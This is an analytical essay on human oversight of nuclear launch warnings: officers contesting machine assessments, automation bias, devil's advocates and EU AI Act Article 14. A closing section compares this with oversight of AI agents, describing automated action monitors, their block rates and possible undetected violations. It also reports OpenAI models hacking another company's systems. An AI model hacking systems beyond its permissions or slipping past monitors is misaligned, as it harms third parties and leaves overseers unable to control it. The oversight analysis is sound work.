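One objection to any control built in beforehand is that its designers cannot foresee the crisis. They may prepare for a large surprise attack and then face a single missile from an unknown submarine, or a false warning during peace talks. A rule that seemed sensible when it was written could then be disastrous.

During the false alarm of 1983, Petrov doubted the warning partly because it showed only five missiles. Soviet engineers could have turned his reasoning into a software rule that discarded any warning of five missiles or fewer. That would have prevented the same false alarm from recurring, but it would also have hidden a real small attack. The rule would have applied regardless of other evidence, which Petrov could weigh alongside the number of missiles.

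This is a strong argument against using design to decide how a state should respond, as an automatic retaliation system would. It is much weaker against limits that only prevent a launch. The designer of a coded lock doesn't need to know why a future officer might want to fire without authority, because the lock stops the officer whatever the reason. Designers can also prepare for surprises by giving people time, separate evidence and a way to stop.

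The Air Force's 1994 manual applied this principle to the locks. The device that controls authorisation could block arming or launching, but it could never stop an operator from making the weapon safe or locking it again.

Limits that only prevent a launch still carry a risk. If an attack destroyed the links that transmit the codes, a crew might be unable to retaliate, and a weaker threat of retaliation might tempt an enemy to attack. A government has to decide in peacetime whether to accept that risk or let crews hold the codes.

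## How officers could challenge a machine's warning or assessment

A coded lock cannot detect a false warning, so a state also depends on officers to notice when something is wrong and object. Their objections will achieve little unless the warning is contestable, meaning that an official can give reasons for doubting it early enough to affect the decision.

The idea of contestability comes mostly from research on automated decisions about civilians, such as whether to approve a loan. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines it narrowly, as giving the person affected information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) also counts a system's human operators among those who can challenge it. This wider definition suits a warning centre better, because the warning an officer doubts is not about that officer.

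To challenge a machine's conclusion, an officer needs grounds for doubting it, standing (a recognised right to object), enough time, and a rule that gives the objection some effect. This contestability is different from explainability, which means showing how the software reached its conclusion, for example by highlighting the bright spot it classified as a missile plume. An officer could understand the explanation perfectly and still be unable to challenge the conclusion.

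### What counts as grounds

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that explanations of a model's output usually provide weak grounds for challenging it. Suppose an explanation reveals that the software would have classified an almost identical signal as harmless. At most, this proves that the software is wrong about some signal close to this one. Most models make errors on some inputs, so the officer still couldn't say that this warning was false.

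Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision, including incorrect input and evidence that the software left out. If the software used an outdated satellite position, an officer could correct it, run the software again and see whether the missile track disappeared. The omitted evidence could be a radar search that covered the right part of the sky and found nothing.

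A third kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Engineers can train ten models that use the same data and do equally well in tests. If seven of them classify a signal as a missile and three do not, at least three must be wrong. A state that had picked one of the ten at random would have had at least a 30 per cent chance of getting one that was wrong about this signal. Agreement among the models would be less reassuring if they had all learned from the same recordings.

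These arguments concern people who know their own circumstances and have time to prove them. A rejected loan applicant, for example, can find an old payslip, but an officer knows about the supposed missile only from sensors.

### What an officer would need

To challenge a warning or assessment, an officer needs the sensor data, the condition of each sensor, and a list of the inputs the software used. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) argues that people need information to understand a decision, decide whether to contest it, and support their challenge. Including missing inputs in the list would help with all three, because a blank is easy to overlook on a busy screen.

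Officers also need to know where each claim came from and whether AI produced it. US intelligence agencies already have rules on this. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, governs how analysts identify their sources. According to Federal News Network, a newer standard covers how to cite AI-generated reporting, including the output of generative AI.

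The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, goes further and labels products that have "not been touched by human hands". ExecutiveGov reports that it was the first US intelligence agency to use such a label routinely, and that its director, Frank Whitworth, wanted the president and military commanders to understand the label. Breaking Defense reports that the label includes a small table that distinguishes between a machine interpreting an image and a machine distributing the result.

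The label as described gives the type and level of AI involvement, but an officer would also need the model's name and version. In the earlier example of the misidentified convoy, an officer could have discovered that all the evidence came from one model if each summary of the claim had kept the model's name. Shanahan argues that national decision-makers must understand what role AI played in the intelligence and recommendations they receive. A general "AI was used" label would give them little information once nearly every report carried it.

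An officer also needs well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) assigns a range to each term for likelihood, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. It treats an analyst's confidence separately, as a judgment of how good the basis for the estimate is, and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. McMahon's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) traces the standards to a law that Congress passed in 2004, after the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes.

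A warning that followed these standards might read: "An attack is likely. Our confidence is low because no radar has reported yet." An officer could challenge that much more easily than the words "high confidence". Under the standards, analysts should also name, where appropriate, indicators that would change their judgment, so the warning could include a time by which a lack of radar detections would cast doubt on it. But ODNI wrote the standards for intelligence reports. Engineers could calibrate software's ability to recognise missile launches, but not its estimate that a nuclear attack has begun.

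Officers can do little to challenge a machine's warning if all their evidence has passed through one model. They need some evidence from outside it, such as radar data that a different program or a person has interpreted.

### Who may object, and what happens next

*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) treats the scope of a challenge as a policy decision that comes before the steps for reviewing the challenge. A warning centre would likewise have to decide in advance which officer on each shift may object and what that officer may object to.

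The intelligence agencies have such arrangements, but the procedures are slow. ODNI requires each agency to name a person or office to respond to analysts' concerns about standards. An independent ombuds also takes complaints confidentially, so that analysts can raise them "without fear of reprisal". Analysts outside ODNI must normally complete their own agency's procedures before going to the ombuds, and nobody could do that in the three minutes before a first warning report.

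An objection could lower the confidence level from high to medium. On Blair's timetable, a medium rating would still start the emergency call, but the president would not learn why the rating had changed. An objection could also trigger a recheck, which might find the fault but would take time if the report had to wait. Or it could go to the president with the assessment. The intelligence standards already call for significant differences of judgment to reach the people who use a report.

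The best rule would probably be to send the report on time with the officer's objection attached, and to start the recheck at once. The officer could then influence the assessment but not block the report. The confidence level would change only if the recheck found a problem.

Officers who object also need protection. A state could promise not to punish anyone who used the official channel and gave a reason, even if the warning turned out to be real. Confidentiality would not help a member of a small crew, because everyone in the room would know who had objected.

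### One false warning, minute by minute

Suppose an unusual reflection of sunlight leads warning software to report 200 missiles with high confidence. An officer sees that the assessment contains no radar evidence. In this imagined case, radar would detect real missiles by minute 13. The other times are based on Blair's.

| Minute | Without the provisions | With the provisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Software drafts a report: "high confidence" | The draft adds: "satellite data only, radar due by minute 13" |
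| 3–4 | The officer notices the gap but has no way to record it, and approves the report | The officer objects that there is only one kind of evidence, and the report goes out on time with the objection |
| 4–9 | Senior officers assemble the call | They do the same, while a colleague examines the raw satellite data and confirms that the radar is working |
| 9–10 | The president hears "high confidence" and a recommended strike | The president also hears that radar should confirm or contradict the warning by minute 13 |
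| 12 | The president orders the strike | The president waits |
| 13 | Radar has found nothing, but nobody has the task of reporting this | The officer reports that a working radar has found nothing |
| 17 | The first missiles leave their silos | The president has not ordered a strike |

At minute 3, real missiles would still be below the radar's horizon, so the lack of radar evidence does not suggest a false alarm. The officer can object only that the report sounds better supported than it is. By minute 13, the lack of radar evidence is a much stronger sign of a false alarm. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that radar finds nothing after 90 per cent of false warnings and 5 per cent of real ones. If officers had thought an attack 9 per cent likely, its probability falls to about 0.5 per cent. Even if they had thought it 91 per cent likely, it falls to about 36 per cent.

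A radar that finds nothing does not set off an alarm, so the decisive evidence in the left-hand column may never reach anyone who could cancel the order, even though it exists four minutes before the launch. The objection makes an officer responsible for looking for it.

If the attack were real, the radar would detect the missiles, the officer would withdraw the objection, and the president would still have four minutes to decide. But the provisions cannot make a president wait, and a president could order a strike at minute 10, before the radar results were available.

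### Experiments on explanations and agreement

Much of the research on AI advice suggests that showing people more of a system's reasoning makes them follow its advice more often, whether or not the advice is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 people who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each person judged whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1.

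The model judged each car separately from its photographs and its specifications, and also gave an overall verdict based on both. Some participants saw only the overall verdict, while others also saw the two separate verdicts, written explanations, or both. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement did not make the overall verdict more likely to be right.

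The last column of the table shows D, the measure from the discussion of nominal control. Here D is the share of wrong advice that people rejected minus the share of correct advice that they rejected.

| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 0.12 |
| Overall verdict, separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 0.13 |
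| Separate verdicts agreed but were hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% | 0.08 |
| Separate verdicts agreed and were visible | 80.0% | 25.0% | 0.05 |
| Separate verdicts disagreed but were hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% | 0.15 |
| Separate verdicts disagreed and were visible | 69.4% | 46.7% | 0.16 |

The fullest display raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent, but D hardly changed. People did better because they followed the adviser more often and it was mostly correct. Always following it would have made them correct 75 per cent of the time. Seeing agreement made them catch fewer mistakes, but seeing disagreement had almost no effect.

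Explanations also made people follow correct advice more often, but did not measurably help them catch errors. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found explanations added no benefit, on average, beyond that of the AI's prediction alone.

Judging car prices is very different from judging a nuclear warning. The participants were not trained for the task, they received a fixed payment, and each group of cars included only eight on which the AI was wrong. The researchers deliberately made disagreement uninformative, so the study cannot show whether officers would use disagreement that did signal errors. The result for agreement is more worrying for a warning centre. If one model interpreted both satellite and radar data, a display with "missile" under each heading would look like two independent confirmations, and officers might object less often.

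*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong AI output, into two groups. Some encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves, and others help them understand the system and how certain it is. Asking officers to record their own rating before they see the software's is an example of the first group. Explanations belong to the second, and the car experiment gives little support to them as a way to catch errors. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which making it harder to just accept advice reduced over-reliance, though it took people more effort.

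Officers may find it slightly easier to challenge a machine's assessment if another machine gives a different one. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people conformed more when several AI advisers agreed, and a single adviser that differed from the rest partly relieved the pressure to conform. But disagreement among the advisers did not necessarily make people's decisions more accurate.

### Officers whose job is to disagree

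Some intelligence services appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. Israeli military intelligence set up an office for this after the 1973 Yom Kippur war, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*. William Colby, the CIA's director, proposed a similar arrangement for US intelligence after the same war, but *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* reports that his proposal never led to a decision.

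Dutch military intelligence also has a devil's advocate team, which first reviewed reports and later began reviewing methods and organisation as well. In *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence*, Claver warns of "contrarian fatigue", in which colleagues tire of constant objections. These accounts describe how the offices work but do not measure how many errors the offices caught.

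Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already prefer. Experiments suggest that real disagreement prevents this more effectively than an assigned devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found this in a study of 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone initially preferred the same option, while in others one person disagreed with the majority. Some groups also had a devil's advocate. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract, finds only mixed support for assigned devil's advocates.

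The groups in such experiments held a discussion, but a warning crew has almost no time for one. An officer ordered to argue against every alert would also soon become predictable. Real disagreement might be more likely if two officers received different data and each wrote down a rating before they talked.

### Lost time, missed attacks and sabotage

Commanders could argue that they have no time for a challenge. Holding the report for a recheck would cause a delay. Attaching an objection to the report would take much less time, but it would use some of the president's attention. Reading out a ten-second objection would take a sixth of the STRATCOM commander's one-minute briefing. The rule should therefore limit the objection to one sentence that gives the grounds and the time when new evidence is due. The fuller check could continue while officers assemble the call.

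Officers can challenge a machine's warning or assessment without slowing the decision itself, as Amoroso and colleagues propose, since the objection in the imagined case delayed neither the report nor the briefing.

A more serious worry is that officers would challenge a real warning. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but made people reject more good advice. The car buyers rejected the AI's advice in 30.5 per cent of cases, and the advice was right in about two-thirds of those.

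That ratio depends on how often the machine is right. If 9 per cent of warnings were real, people with the car buyers' average skill would be right in about 93 per cent of their objections, because most warnings would be false. But they would still reject about 28 per cent of the real ones. The risk of rejecting a real warning is a strong reason not to let one officer block a report, but a weaker reason to keep the officer's doubts from the president, who can weigh them against the other evidence.

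An adversary could also try to provoke objections. It might jam the radar during a real attack so that an officer reports a lack of confirmation and the president waits. An officer who objects must therefore say whether the radar is working and has found nothing, or has stopped working. Only the first is evidence of a false alarm. A sudden failure might even be evidence of an attack, because an attacker has a reason to cause one.

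Even then, a hacker might still make a jammed radar appear to be working, or a disloyal officer might invent a reason for doubt. Since an objection could not stop the report, the likely damage would be a few minutes of hesitation. That would matter most to a country that relied on missiles in silos.

### Challenges that have to come before a crisis

Many of the best grounds for an objection take days or months to find. Three minutes into a warning, an officer cannot train nine rival models to see whether they agree, or find out whether the software was ever trained or tested on images with this kind of sunlight. Engineers could do both in peacetime, then run the rival models alongside the main one so that any disagreement appeared on the screen with the warning. A devil's advocate's office would also be useful in peacetime, when it would have time to examine the training data and test results.

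Officers also need practice at objecting. The participants in the car experiment never learned whether their decisions were right, so they could not learn when to distrust the advice. Officers can learn after an exercise which warnings were false. The workshop at the Federation of American Scientists recommended training in critical thinking for people who work with AI under high stress. Some of its attendees feared that staff who relied on machines would lose skills and panic if the system failed.

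A warning centre should keep a record of every false alert and every objection, including who turned out to be right. ODNI already requires intelligence agencies to review their reports regularly, and its ombuds to track and categorise complaints. With such a record, an officer might be able to say at minute 3, "This model was wrong in 12 of its last 15 alerts with the sun at this angle." Saying this takes a few seconds and gives the president a specific reason to wait for the radar. The record would have to stay secret, because an adversary could use it to learn how to fool the model. It would be a less reliable guide whenever a supplier replaced the model, so the centre would have to repeat the exercises before the new version went into service.

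## What nuclear launch authority shows about human oversight of advanced AI

People outside nuclear warning centres also have to judge a machine's output in limited time. Courts, police forces, welfare agencies and AI companies make a promise similar to the nuclear one, that a person will approve or supervise what software recommends or does. Critics claim that requiring a person's approval can make a system acceptable to the public without giving that person control over it. Nuclear launch is a demanding test of this claim because few reviewers have as much formal power as a US president, who can prevent a launch by not ordering one.

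### Approval without control

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes a detailed case for the claim in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee algorithms in government. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

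A rule against solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy because any human involvement is enough. An agency could comply by having a clerk approve every output. The Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons has a similar weakness, because a leader's final decision satisfies it regardless of what software did beforehand.

Discretion helps only if people know when to use it. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often rejected advice from risk-assessment software to release defendants before trial. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The judges had control over the outcome, but their interventions tended to make it worse.

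None of the documents that called for "meaningful" oversight defined it precisely, but they suggested that reviewers should be able to override the software, understand how it works and consider other evidence. Green found little experimental evidence that the first two improve decisions. The third is hard to achieve, because automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

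Green also argues that these policies give people a false sense of security. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is useless. The court therefore still had to decide whether the program was good enough to influence a sentence.

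General Cotton promised that AI would speed up decisions while staying subordinate to human authority. Those goals can be compatible, since better analysis can inform a decision without dictating it. But his promise leaves open whether the analysis would be accurate enough to trust. If STRATCOM would not trust a program to influence the president, adding an officer's approval would not make the program more accurate.

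Green's evidence comes mostly from courts, policing and experiments published by 2021, and not all of it counts against human oversight. He mentions a child welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure. Suppose software makes one error in 100 outputs, and a reviewer catches it but wrongly rejects five correct outputs. Replacing one mistake with five would be a bad result in most offices. In a warning centre it could be an excellent one, if the uncaught error would have started a war and the wrong rejections caused only short delays. Poor average performance is therefore a weaker argument against human checks on nuclear launch than against human checks on routine decisions, though the reviewer still needs evidence that could expose the rare error.

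### The person nearest the failure

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how reviewers with little control over an automated system can be blamed when it fails. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person absorbs the blame for the failure, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought too much water was flowing, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Early newspaper reports blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have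 been minor. The operators did make the accident worse, but they acted on wrong information in a control room that other people had designed, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started it.

A warning officer who approved a false report of an attack could end up in the same position as the plant operators. The log would show the officer's name, even if the officer could not have discovered the mistake from the display. A president is less like the operators, who could not redesign their control room, because a president can order better sensors, attend exercises or adopt a slower alert posture years before a crisis. A president who did none of this would be partly responsible for having only seven minutes and one source of evidence.

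The same distinction applies to other senior officials. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigation and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. They had investigated badly, but the chief and the suppliers had given them a tool with that error rate.

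A reviewer who expects to be blamed for mistakes may take more care, but this helps only when more care could have revealed the mistake.

### What European law asks of a reviewer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026. High-risk systems include those with some sensitive uses, such as identifying people from their faces at a distance. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it does not apply to nuclear command.

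Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias.

This is much more specific than any nuclear pledge, but Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. A reviewer could understand automation bias and still have only 20 seconds for each case. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal paper, argues that the duty to make people aware of the bias will be hard to enforce. It also finds that the Act, by focusing on the companies that supply AI, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an employer who doubles a reviewer's workload can make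 a supplier's warning about the bias ineffective.

Article 14 includes a form of two-person rule. When a system identifies someone remotely by biometric data, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. This is a more useful model for a warning centre than the missile crews' rule, because the reviewers have to check whether the machine is right, rather than whether an order is genuine. A large exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, so a case like the one in Detroit could fall outside it.

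### Supervised research inside an AI company

The most detailed recent figures on oversight of capable AI come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" when it can do most of a task after a general instruction, under a person's supervision. Anthropic found no area of the work in which Claude operated fully autonomously.

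The company derived the estimate from internal records such as Slack messages. It indicates how much work Claude did under supervision, but not how often the supervisors found a mistake or changed the result. Work could count towards the 26 per cent whether a supervisor rewrote half of it or accepted all of it.

Anthropic also described how it monitors its AI agents. In August, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another automated system looks at activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a human.

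If people spent 20 seconds on each of a billion decisions a month, they would need about 5.6 million hours a month, or some 35,000 full-time reviewers. So a machine approves most individual actions, and people are at best on the loop. This may be a sensible way to use scarce human attention, but its safety depends on what the monitors miss. A block rate of one in 47,000 could mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong or that the monitor often misses violations. To tell these apart, the company would have to measure how many known violations the monitor catches.

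### Five points of comparison

The table compares a launch decision made after a warning with the oversight of capable AI in offices and companies.

| Point | Nuclear launch after a warning | Oversight of capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | About seven minutes, because missiles are on their way | Seconds to days, mostly as the organisation chooses |
| Independent information | Radar, if it reports in time | Often available, if the reviewer has time to look |
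| Real alternatives | Wait, refuse or choose a prepared strike | Reject, correct, repeat the work or stop the system |
| Cost of refusing | Possible loss of missiles, and fear of weakening deterrence | Usually delay and expense, sometimes harm to a person |
| Feedback from past errors | False alarms and exercises, but no real nuclear attacks | Frequent, though some errors stay hidden |

The closest parallel is time pressure, although its causes differ. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, which holds that speeding up one part of a process leaves the slower parts to limit the whole. If a program takes 80 hours to write and 20 to review, AI that writes it almost instantly makes the work at most five times faster.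 Any further gain has to come from faster review, so managers have a reason to shorten it. Unlike a president facing an incoming missile, they could also reduce the time pressure by deciding to produce less code.

In both settings, it can be difficult to get information that is independent of the system being checked. A programmer can run tests on AI-written code, much as a warning officer can wait for radar data. But if the same model wrote both the code and the tests, the code may pass only because the model made the same mistake in both.

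Reviewers of AI usually have better alternatives than a president does, and they lose less by refusing. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A company that pauses loses money and perhaps its lead over competitors, but it can resume later. Refusal can still do harm, as when a judge overrides advice to release a defendant and keeps someone in jail who might have committed no crime.

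Feedback is the largest advantage AI oversight has over oversight of nuclear launches. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reports that OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models in September 2026 and promised to publish such reports regularly. Companies can use each case to improve a model and the way people check it. Some errors stay hidden, though. For example, a court that detains a defendant can't find out whether that person would have been safe to release.

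### Where the comparison fails

A launch decision is rare and impossible to undo, and one person makes it while an adversary may be trying to deceive or destroy the command system. Most AI oversight involves many small decisions that someone can correct afterwards. The president's difficulties in a seven-minute crisis are therefore poor evidence about a programmer who has a day to review code and can restore the old version if it fails. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a criticism of one kind of military AI does not always apply to another.

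*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats three differences between nuclear weapons and AI that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead AI development. Nuclear weapons need large physical facilities, while AI is digital. AI also changes much faster.

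When decisions are frequent, auditors can check a sample of them. They will probably find common errors this way but are likely to miss a single disastrous one. Suppose AI agents take a million actions and one in 1,000 is harmful. A random sample of 3,000 would include at least one harmful action about 95 per cent of the time, so an auditor would probably learn of the problem. If only one action in the million is harmful, the same sample has a 0.3 per cent chance of including it.

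The nuclear comparison is useful again for AI decisions that are rare and hard to reverse. For example, a company that publishes a powerful model's files can't retrieve every copy, so it has to judge the danger beforehand, without a long record of similar decisions. Allowing AI to build its own successor with little human involvement might be another such decision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, warns that full self-improvement of this kind might increase the risk of humans losing control over AI systems.

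### Borrowing from nuclear practice

Nuclear commands give different people authority at different stages, and the most dangerous steps need more than one person. Liu and Xu similarly propose that an AI's authority should depend on risk. The AI could handle routine work such as data entry by itself, make suggestions under supervision when the risk is moderate, and only assist a human decision-maker when the risk is high. They add that a human's choice must change the outcome. For instance, if a doctor corrects a diagnosis, the system must use the corrected version.

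An AI company could apply the two-person rule for nuclear launches by requiring two people to approve an irreversible release, while letting one employee approve a reversible code change. The second approver would need separate evidence, such as test results from another team, to add an independent judgment.

Periodic independent review also carries over to AI, where it has already begun. In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the AI research and development part of an Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026). METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Among other things, it criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey, and found that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

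That November METR published a further assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had extensive access to the company. Anthropic could remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know that the conclusions rest on evidence they can't check. A nuclear fail-safe review could likewise list the kinds of evidence it withheld without revealing their contents.

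Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reviewers who stay could notice changes that an inspection once every few decades would miss, though they might become reluctant to criticise people they work beside. They would also have no test for dangerous behaviour in an AI model that is as widely accepted as the measurements arms inspectors have used. Fujimoto and Benz note that inspectors under a 1987 treaty could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons.

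### Measuring the reviewers

Nuclear commands could in turn adopt a stricter standard for human oversight of machines. Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm in important decisions, it should justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not proceed without approval. If the evidence was lacking, the agency could not use the algorithm, even if a person was available to approve its output.

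Testers could gather the evidence by placing errors among a reviewer's ordinary cases. If the reviewer caught 120 of 200 errors, the detection rate would be 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Testers should also count the correct outputs that the reviewer rejected, because they need that number to calculate D, the measure that shows when a leader's control is only nominal.

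An office that reviews hundreds of cases a week could collect these results in a few months. A warning crew that faced only 20 false alarms in exercises and caught 12 would have the same rate of 60 per cent, but with a margin of error of about 21 points. Nuclear commands would therefore need to run many more exercises or combine results from several crews. They could also test which working methods help. Green cites research in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion, which supports having warning officers record their own rating first.

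The public approval Green wants would be difficult to get for secret warning software. Legislators with security clearances could do part of the job by requiring a minimum detection rate before the software enters service. They would learn how well the warning crews perform, but they would learn how well the president performs only if the president also took the test.
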